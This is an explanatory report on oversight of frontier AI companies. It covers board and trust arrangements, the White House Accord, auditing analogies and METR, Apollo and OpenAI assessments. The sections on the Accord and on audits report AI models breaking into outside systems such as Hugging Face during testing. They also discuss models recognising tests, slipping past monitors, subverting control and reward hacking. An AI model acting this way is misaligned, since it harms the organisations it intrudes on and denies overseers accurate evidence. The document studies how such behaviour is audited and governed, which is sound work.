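Before February 2026, Anthropic's framework committed the company to pause if a model's capabilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle, regardless of what competitors did. The third version, in force from 24 February, replaced the unilateral commitments with recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals and the risk reports. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the world could end up less safe.

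Under the new rules, Anthropic can state that the risk from the industry as a whole is unacceptably high and still proceed. GovAI sees some value in this, because a company that would once have kept quiet can now raise the alarm. The drawback is that a judgement by managers, and in marginal-risk cases by directors and trustees, has replaced a fixed rule. Outsiders could have noticed a breach of the old promise, but they will find it much harder to tell whether trustees approved a risk for good reasons.

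Since the first version in 2023, changes to Anthropic's framework have needed the board's approval after consultation with the trust. The directors therefore had to vote for the February version, and Anthropic had to consult the trustees first, but the trustees had no veto. It is not publicly known whether any trustee objected, and the trustees did not visibly punish anyone afterwards. Kreps was the only director to leave in the following months, and loops attributes his resignation to a probable conflict of interest.

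The framework is voluntary, as Anthropic (2026) acknowledged when announcing the change, and by July it had reached version 3.4. It gives the trustees their strongest say over a release, but the board only has to consult them before rewriting it.

The trustees have a place to object in public. Anthropic plans to publish a *Public Benefit Report* every year, and the first ends with commentary from the trust (Anthropic, 2026). A trustee who thought the company had betrayed its mission could say so there, though the company publishes the report.

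### A public accusation and a delayed training run

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research and advocacy group, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." It accused the company of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February change. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

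The prospectus gives the first accusation some support. Mowshowitz reads it as making self-improvement the core of the business plan, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Anthropic answers the accusation about dropped commitments as it did in February, by arguing that pausing alone might hand the lead to someone worse. The signatories and the company disagree about whether a careful developer does more good by staying at the front or by refusing to race. The trustees' job is to form a view on this question, and they have better information than any signatory, but they do not appear to have stated a view publicly.

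Twelve days after the statement, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

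Anthropic's delay was a modest unilateral pause, made after the company had given up its promise to pause alone, which is awkward for both sides of the argument. By Mowshowitz's account, the company had said in its prospectus a month earlier that it would not slow the frontier by itself. Amodei announced the delay, and nothing public shows that the directors ordered it or that the trustees asked for it. The ownership structure may still have helped. With 50.1% of the general votes, the founders could slow down eleven days after the listing without fear that new shareholders would vote them out, though the same votes would also protect them if they decided to speed up.

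By contrast, when the US government wanted Anthropic's two most advanced models withdrawn in June, it used export controls, and the company had to comply whatever its trustees thought. The trustees cannot issue a comparable order. Their judgement also depends on evidence that others find weak. METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited.

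### Google's nine-day council

Google's arrangement for outside advice was much simpler. On 26 March 2019, Kent Walker, then its senior vice president for global affairs, announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. The council was meant to help apply the AI principles Google had published the year before, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon drone programme. Its eight members were due to meet four times that year to consider issues such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. They included the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the former diplomat William Burns, and Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company.

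Most of the trouble came from the appointment of Kay Coles James, then president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Google employees objected to her statements about transgender people and immigrants, and more than 2,000 of them signed a petition for her removal. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Defenders of the appointment saw a case for including conservatives on a body meant to represent a range of views. On 4 April Google told Vox that the council could not work as intended and that the company was "going back to the drawing board."

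The council never met, so its failure is not evidence about the quality of outside advice. It does show that a body is weak when a company creates it by announcement. Google chose every member, gave the council no power over any product, and could end it with a statement to a journalist. Google's employees, who were not part of the plan, had more effect in nine days than the council ever had. People also protest about appointments to public agencies, sometimes for years, but the agency continues because a law created it and only lawmakers can abolish it.

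DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, had already set up a more substantial panel in 2016, inviting unpaid outsiders to scrutinise its work with British hospitals. The reviewers had a budget and published annual reports that criticised the company where they saw fit. Their freedom to publish made them useful to patients and journalists but did not protect them from a reorganisation, and the panel ended after Google decided to absorb DeepMind's health team.

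### Google DeepMind's internal councils

Google's current review bodies have no outside members. Google DeepMind has described two of them. The Responsibility and Safety Council, led by DeepMind's chief operating officer and its vice president for responsibility, reviews research and projects against Google's AI principles. The AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, considers extreme risks from very powerful future systems.

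On paper, Google's internal reviewers have a power that Anthropic's trustees mostly lack, which is to approve certain models before release. The 2025 versions of Google's safety framework allowed the general release of a model that had reached a critical capability level only after an appropriate governance body had judged the safety case adequate. If Heron belonged to Google, it would stay unreleased until the reviewers approved it.

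The reviewers are insiders who can easily find out about a model, but they work for the company that wants to sell it. Google can also change the framework, the councils or their members without asking anyone. Outsiders learn little about what the councils decide. Google published a document on Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety tests about three weeks after making the model available in March 2025. The councils may have examined the model carefully before or during those weeks, but a customer or a legislator would have had to trust Google's account of that.

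### Axon and the Taser drone

Axon set up its board in 2018 with outside experts in policing, law, technology and civil liberties. The board had a real remit and, for several years, some success. In 2019 it concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify putting it on police body cameras, and Axon agreed not to do so. Advice was enough in this case, and it was probably easier to accept because the feature did not yet work well.

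A harder case was the proposal by Axon's founder and chief executive, Rick Smith, to fit a Taser to a remotely piloted drone so that police could stop a dangerous person without shooting them. After long discussion with the company, the board voted eight to four in spring 2022 against even a limited trial with police forces. The majority worried that officers would use force more often if they could use it from a distance, and that the burden would fall on communities already heavily policed. The four who disagreed also had a serious point, since a drone that replaced a gun might save lives.

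On 24 May a gunman killed nineteen children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Smith announced that Axon would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings, supported by networks of cameras. The plan was much broader than the police trial the board had just rejected, and members had very little warning. They objected publicly the same day. Within four days Smith had paused the project and nine members, a majority of the board, had resigned.

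The board's vote against the trial did not stop Smith, but the resignations seem to have helped bring about the pause. The vote was private and he could set it aside, whereas nine experts resigning together made news, and Axon sells to police departments that answer to city councils. When Smith announced the pause, he also said he regretted that some members had chosen to withdraw, so he knew the board was breaking up. Nobody can separate the effect of the resignations from that of the wider outcry over armed drones in schools.

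The members could resign only once, and doing so meant giving up their briefings, their access to engineers and their chance to influence the next product. The method also depends on timing. Axon had announced an idea and could still drop it. If the nine had resigned over an AI model the day after its release, with copies of its weights already circulating, the publicity would have come too late.

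Axon later set up an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which again could only advise. It also moved further into drones. In 2023 it bought Sky-Hero, which makes small tactical drones for indoor use, and in 2024 it bought Dedrone, which detects and tracks hostile drones. Neither purchase revived the school project, which Smith had paused but never promised to abandon.

Axon later reopened the question of face recognition on body cameras, which its first board had seemed to settle. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, had begun testing Axon cameras that could recognise the faces of about 7,000 people on a watch list. Smith described the trial as early field research, and face recognition had improved since 2019, so it was reasonable to reconsider the old advice. Barry Friedman, the New York University law professor who had chaired the original board,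 thought Axon was going ahead without enough public debate or expert scrutiny. He made his objection to a reporter, as he no longer had a vote, access to the test results or a board seat he could resign in protest.

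## Self-regulation across the industry: the White House Accord and the proposed standards body

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each designed their own oversight. On 29 September 2026, they and three other companies adopted a common design when their leaders and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Accord is a voluntary agreement on controls, audits and board oversight for frontier models. "Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body for the industry.

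### Who wrote the Accord and who signed it

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, came up with the idea for the accord and circulated the draft. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation between Zuckerberg and the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner the week before. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, gathered support among the other executives, and he and administration officials helped shape the text. Companies that help write their own rules can agree on them quickly, but they are unlikely to agree to much that they would find painful.

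Zuckerberg and Huang signed, along with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop large models, did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos both attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to the accord. No Chinese developer signed either. Microsoft does not seem to object to voluntary pledges in general, since in December it joined Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia in signing the ten Dumfries House Principles for responsible AI, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III (LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

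### The four layers

The Accord's text fits on one page. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of its wording, which commits each company to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Controls on the model. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and must ensure that models do not break into technical systems.

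2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes any problems.

3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.

4. An independent committee of the board of directors. It oversees and receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and it ensures that the company fixes what they find.

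The Accord's wording about break-ins reflects recent events. Besides OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed its own incident (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). All of these incidents began during tests. The Accord's controls apply during training as well as deployment, so they should cover such tests.

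The direct reporting line to the board committee is also useful. If an outside auditor reported to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for instance, members could compare the auditor's findings with what management had told them.

How much else would change depends on the company. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) point out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the signatories already take some of the steps or have promised to. OpenAI and Anthropic already had board committees for safety. At Meta, Zuckerberg holds most of the shareholder votes, so the directors on an independent committee would owe their seats to him while checking his decisions.

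### The December deadlines

The Accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed on some with the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force, which is chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to hold" a meeting of its independent board committee to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, cites a White House statement for these commitments. The roadmaps are also to cover cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026).

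Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor, which broke the story, as writing that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement." That seems fair, since anyone will be able to ask on 1 January which companies have hired an auditor. But the companies are to hire their auditors a month before their standards are due, and the auditors will presumably apply those standards. Each company also writes its own standards, so a clean audit could mean something different at each of the six.

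Suppose the company that built the imaginary model Heron had signed the Accord. Heron failed its audit because the auditors got past its filter 80 times when the standard allowed 20. The Accord has no such standard, so the company could set its own limit at 100 and Heron would pass.

If the auditors reported a serious weakness anyway, the board committee would have to make sure the company fixed it, but the company could still release Heron on 1 June and repair the filter in August. It would not have to publish the auditors' report. The auditors might not even have finished by June, because the December deadline is only for hiring them. The Accord provides no penalty if the company ignores the report.

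Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the new controls are supposed to monitor. The task force and the companies will communicate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. This is convenient for officials but could make it harder for them to see which company is lagging.

Trump calls the Accord "morally binding," but ordinary law may give it slightly more force. A company that advertises a safety promise and breaks it could face a claim that it deceived its customers, and the Federal Trade Commission has often brought such claims over broken privacy promises. But Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not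 the commission.

The task force has taken a sterner tone. In October its leaders told AI companies that slow notification of incidents and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated," but did not explain what they would do about either. At its first official meeting that week, the task force began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It discussed no new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

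### What Congress changed after Enron

American companies have long had similar layers of checks on their accounts. The energy company Enron had a version of all four: financial controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor (Arthur Andersen), and an audit committee chaired by a former Stanford accounting professor. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts in outside partnerships.

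Andersen had little reason to challenge Enron's accounting. In 2000 it earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for other work. No public body inspected auditors, and accounting firms reviewed one another instead. In January 2002, a month after Enron's bankruptcy, Andersen announced that it had passed a review by its rival Deloitte.

In July 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It kept the existing layers of oversight, gave independent directors more control over auditors, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to supervise audit firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates financial markets, appoints the board's members and approves its rules.

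| | Accounts of US listed companies | Safety controls under the Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who hires the auditor | Independent directors on the audit committee | Not specified |
| Other work for the same client | The law bars most consulting | No rule |
| Standard | Public accounting and auditing standards | Each company's own minimum standards |
| Due date | Every year, with the annual report | None for finishing an audit |
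| Who inspects the auditor | The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board | Nobody |
| Who sees the opinion | Anyone | The board committee |
| Effect of a failed audit | The SEC does not accept the accounts, and the company risks losing its stock exchange listing | The committee sees that the company fixes the problem |
| Personal liability | Executives who wilfully certify false accounts face up to 20 years in prison | None |

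In *SOX after Ten Years*, Coates and Srinivasan (2014) reviewed more than 120 papers and concluded that financial reporting appeared to have improved after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but that there was only weak evidence that the Act was the cause. Researchers struggle to isolate its effect because so much else changed at the same time, including investors' attitudes after Enron. The Act's costs were substantial and fell most heavily on smaller companies, though they declined over time.

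There is better evidence about inspecting auditors, which the Accord does not provide for. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, found that more than 600 small audit firms, each with fewer than 100 listed clients, left the market after the Act. The firms that left had done worse work, on average, than those that stayed. Their former clients' new auditors were more likely to warn that the clients might not survive as businesses. So the prospect of inspection seems to have driven out some of the auditors who were least willing to give such warnings.

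Some foreign governments let American inspectors examine local auditors of companies listed in the United States, while others kept the inspectors out. Lamoreaux (2016) compared the two groups in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* and found that auditors open to inspection reported more weaknesses in their clients' controls and issued more warnings that a client might not survive. Since the companies in both groups were listed in the same market, the difference is harder to attribute to a general change in attitudes after Enron.

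Inspection has not made audits reliable. In 2023 the board's staff found that in about 46% of the audits they examined, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for some part of its opinion, up from 40% the year before. Inspectors choose riskier audits, so the figure for all audits is probably lower. But these auditors have detailed standards and know they may be inspected, while an AI auditor hired in December 2026 will have no common standard to follow and no inspector checking its work.

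A safety audit is also harder to standardise than a financial audit. Accountants can check a bank balance against the bank's own records, whereas no outside record gives the probability that a model will help someone make a weapon. Congress could almost immediately copy the Sarbanes-Oxley rules on who hires the auditor and who sees the report, but a standard precise enough for auditors to fail a model would take much longer to write.

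### The standards body and its model, FINRA

The body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could write such a standard. The idea came from a July 2026 essay by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. He proposed a US-led organisation similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms, and argued that testing of frontier models had to be "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous." By mid-September the three companies were discussing a body that would test advanced models before deployment, according to a CNN report cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

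Two weeks later the plan had a name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies had at first wanted federal oversight, but they now planned a body of their own (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). They hope to launch it without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

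Like the planned body, FINRA is a private, non-profit organisation funded by its members. Its power over them comes from federal law. If FINRA suspects a broker of selling unsuitable investments to pensioners and asks for his emails, its rules oblige him to hand them over. If he refuses, FINRA can suspend him and then bar him from the industry. The bar ends his career as a broker, because member firms cannot employ him and almost every firm that trades securities for the public must be a member.

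Congress authorised self-regulatory bodies for brokers in 1938, but a firm could stay outside the one that later became FINRA until Congress made membership compulsory in 1983. More than 3,000 firms now belong to FINRA, and none can escape a ruling by resigning and carrying on the same business.

The government also supervises FINRA through the SEC, which approves most of its rules, inspects its work and hears appeals against its penalties. A broker who loses an appeal at the SEC can go to a federal court. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private organisation should not have the final say over who may do business.

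The planned AI body would have no such law behind it. If its testers failed Heron, the company could dispute the method, release the model and leave the body. The body would still have some influence, because other members could publicise the result and large customers or insurers might insist on a pass. Members might hesitate to go further, because competitors who agree to keep a product off the market risk an antitrust lawsuit. American courts have protected brokers' self-regulation from many such suits, partly because the SEC supervises it.

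The planned body would also try to test every frontier model before deployment, which is closer to a drug regulator's work than to FINRA's. FINRA decides which firms and people may sell investments and disciplines those who break its rules, but it doesn't test most investments before brokers sell them. The AI body would have a broader task than FINRA and less authority to carry it out.

Even FINRA's legal powers did not prevent a serious failure. The financier Allen Stanford sold about $7 billion of fraudulent certificates of deposit, partly through a brokerage that FINRA and its predecessor regulated. A committee of FINRA's own board reported in 2009 that staff had received warnings about the certificates from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. Part of the problem was that examiners doubted whether they had jurisdiction over certificates issued by an offshore bank. Staff at an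 AI standards body could have the same doubt about a model that its developer uses only internally.

### The case for self-policing and the case against it

Trump's main argument is that AI models are so complex that outsiders would struggle to examine them. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he told reporters after the signing. He is right that developers know their models best, but the Accord he signed requires each company to bring in an outside auditor, which would make little sense if outsiders could not understand the models.

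Speed is a better argument for the Accord. The companies went from a dinner conversation to a signed text in about a week, while Congress has reached no agreement on AI legislation. According to Duball, Johnson told reporters that technological progress had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete. Under the Accord, the companies are to meet regularly to update their standards, which they can do without waiting for a vote. But Congress can also move quickly after a scandal. It passed Sarbanes-Oxley less than eight months after Enron's bankruptcy.

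Some supporters see self-regulation as the right long-term arrangement as well as a quick way to start. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the Accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a self-regulatory standard, but says it leaves questions unanswered. Founders and investors at San Francisco's Tech Week in October were delighted with the White House's hands-off approach (KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself*). Small companies have some reason to welcome it, since the costs of Sarbanes-Oxley fell heavily on smaller firms. But a law could avoid much of that problem by applying only to developers of frontier models.

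Critics doubt that the companies will act against their own interests. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that people were putting "so much faith in self-policing" when the consequences of incidents like the recent hacks would only grow. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. That may be too strong, since OpenAI's own committee has delayed releases, according to Zico Kolter. Pascal's point about the race is harder to answer, because a company that delays a model under the Accord has no assurance that the other signatories will do the same, and Microsoft and Amazon have promised nothing under it.

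A New York Times article published on the day of the signing supports the critics. The newspaper reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (as recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If the report is accurate, OpenAI had people who could see a problem coming but could not make managers act. The Accord would at least send such warnings to a committee of directors, but it would not oblige the directors to tell anyone else.

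Miranda Bogen, who directs the governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" on their own. She wants measurement standards, a way to tell affected outsiders about failed checks, a duty to fix what testers find, and clear responsibility for the fixes. The Accord nominally covers the last two by assigning them to a board committee. The planned standards body might provide the measurement standards. Neither plan, as far as the companies have described them, would ensure that outsiders learn of a failed test.

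Elon Musk has suggested that rival companies, including several from China, test each other's models before release. Competitors have the skill and motive to find flaws. But they may also go easy on a rival that will soon be testing them, and Deloitte's favourable review of Andersen, a rival accounting firm, is a discouraging precedent.

The signatories and some of the administration disagree about how much the Accord settles. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called it a start, and Amodei said how to address the risks was "still under discussion." David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, treated the matter as largely settled and announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text is compatible with either view, since it says it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time but doesn't commit anyone to doing so.

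## Independent audit of AI companies

The Accord commits six companies to hiring an outside auditor but does not specify what the auditor should do. People in the industry use "audit" for at least three jobs: testing a model, checking whether a company followed its own safety framework, and judging whether its safety claims are true. A company can do well on the first two even if its main safety claim is false.

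### Tests, compliance checks and safety claims

Testing is the most common of these jobs. Outside experts get access to a model, often shortly before its release, and measure what it can do or how it tends to behave. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's unedited written reasoning. Each test result applies only to the setup used. OpenAI points out that performance also depends on the "harness", the software that lets a model use tools, keep track of a long task and recover from mistakes. An evaluator with a poor harness may underestimate what a determined attacker could do with the same model.

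Apollo Research, a group that studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, thinks testing the finished model is not enough. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, and that much depends on the company's monitors and procedures. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, so examining a finished product could not have prevented the break-in.

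In a compliance check, auditors compare what a company did with what its framework requires. For Heron, the imaginary model with a filter against requests about viruses, they would check whether staff ran every required test and whether the right person approved the results before 1 June. Compliance checks are fairly easy to standardise because auditors have a written rule and a record, but they reveal little if the rule is weak.

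Judging a safety claim is harder. Suppose the company says Heron's safeguards keep the added risk of a biological attack low. Auditors would have to decide what evidence could support that claim and whether the company has it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building outside assessments around such claims, which assessors would try to verify or falsify.

OpenAI used a narrow version of this method for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. To estimate what a malicious user might achieve, its engineers trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat the experiment, so OpenAI asked them to review its methods and results. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the reviewers' comments led to changes in the final procedure, and the company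 gave reasons for the recommendations it rejected. OpenAI still chose the question and decided which recommendations to adopt.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify a company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by models, theft of models or data, and harms such as emotional dependence on AI. The paper grades audits by how much confidence a reader can place in the result, using AI Assurance Levels from AAL-1 to AAL-4.

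At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, take less on trust and examine the company more as a whole, though even a good audit at this level would leave some room for the company to lie. At AAL-4, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4, because the necessary techniques and organisations do not exist. The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 soon for the companies closest to the lead.

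Auditors need more access at each level. They may have to examine a model's internals and training, read the minutes of safety decisions, check how the company allocates its computing power, and interview staff. If auditors cannot account for the company's chips, they cannot rule out a large undisclosed training run. To protect trade secrets, only a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

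The paper insists on auditing the whole company because of what it calls abstraction errors, in which auditors assess one thing correctly but misjudge the company's overall risk. Heron's public version might pass its audit while the company's researchers use another version with no filter. After a June audit, engineers might loosen the filter in July because customers complain about false alarms, so the audit would no longer describe the product. Even if the filter works, a thief might copy Heron from a badly guarded server and run it without one. Brundage and colleagues therefore want an audit's conclusions to lapse when its assumptions stop being true, with new reviews after major changes and automated monitoring in between.

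At the end of 2025, practice was far from this. Most evaluators could only prompt a model and read its answers, and they usually examined it once. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage among the first AAL-1 audits. Staff of METR and Apollo Research contributed to the paper, and both organisations are obvious candidates for the work it recommends. But some of its recommendations would also constrain auditors, including accreditation, disclosure of financial ties, a waiting period for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that inspects American accounting firms.

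### Internal auditors

Internal auditors do a related job as employees of the company. When a safety team builds and tests a filter, for example, internal auditors check on behalf of the directors whether the team tested it properly and whether anyone fixed the faults. They should report to a committee of the board, because they will find it hard to criticise the head of safety if that person sets their pay.

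The main advantage of internal auditors is that they are always at the company. They can read messages, attend meetings and return to a problem months later, while outside auditors arrive with a list of questions and leave after some weeks. At OpenAI, internal auditors might have noticed that the monitors were not running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. But their careers depend on the company, and the public normally never sees their reports.

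Internal auditors sometimes find what outside auditors miss. In 2002 a team at the telecommunications company WorldCom, led by Cynthia Cooper, discovered that managers had disguised about $3.8 billion of ordinary costs as investments. Arthur Andersen, the outside auditor, had approved the accounts. When the finance chief asked Cooper to postpone her work, she went to the chairman of the board's audit committee. She could do this only because she had access to the directors without going through the finance chief.

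### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

The most informative outside examination of an AI company's safety claims so far concerns Anthropic. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, runs to 186 pages and covers misalignment, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. On misalignment, Anthropic argued in several steps that the risk of catastrophe was low:

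- Its models probably lacked strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing.
- The misbehaviour that staff already knew about was unlikely to do great harm.
- Severe misalignment that nobody had noticed was also unlikely.
- Monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop much of the harm that remained.

The steps partly back each other up, so the conclusion can be right even if one of them is weak. The report also contains an assessment by Claude, which is not independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

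METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the claim that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR had access to unredacted versions of both reports.

Three METR researchers read Anthropic's internal version of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as "relatively lightweight" because they relied on that document alone. They could judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusions, but they could not check the evidence.

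Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk from the models it had in July was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Good behavior and close monitoring might also keep more capable successors safe, but the argument that models are not yet able to cause a catastrophe gets weaker as their capabilities improve.

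Jurkovic and colleagues could not rule out that the models were misaligned. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. A finding of low risk is less reassuring if the same methods might have produced it for a dangerous model.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since describing how something slips past a monitor could help others repeat it. But anyone who read only the public version would have placed too much trust in monitoring, the safeguard that has to work if alignment training fails. Publishing more documents would not fully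 solve this problem because some evidence is dangerous to publish, so someone outside the company has to read it in private.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after hearing its comments. This is to Anthropic's credit, but readers can see only the reviews that a company did not veto.

On 5 November METR published a much deeper examination, for which Anthropic had shared a private version of the risk report and extensive internal data on how far AI was speeding up its research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. An early warning is meant to give people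 time to prepare, so a disagreement about whether the models have crossed that threshold is serious even when the present danger is small.

The deeper access came with heavier redaction. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and describe in general terms what was missing. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, but they cannot examine it. Readers of a financial audit cannot see the underlying evidence either, but a public inspector can examine the auditor's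 files.

Even so, the assessment raised concern that the leading companies were close to using AI to build more powerful AI without human help, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which also links to calls for new regulation. Anthropic's trustees, who presumably know at least as much, have prompted no comparable public debate.

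### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On 12 September, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. His promise came after the Hugging Face incident and a similar pledge by Anthropic. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The assessments concentrate on models during training and internal use, stages that pre-release reviews tend to miss.

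Apollo Research will investigate the broadest question, whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them under control. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI assessing whether training encourages such behaviour, whether demanding tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone would detect the reasoning behind it.

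METR will examine OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run, which is valuable because a company that chooses the questions can steer auditors away from its worst problems. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitors.

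For six weeks from early December, Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will study whether OpenAI's alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing the task as intended. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff can see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and many records of earlier training and tests.

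Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is hard to call it an independent audit.

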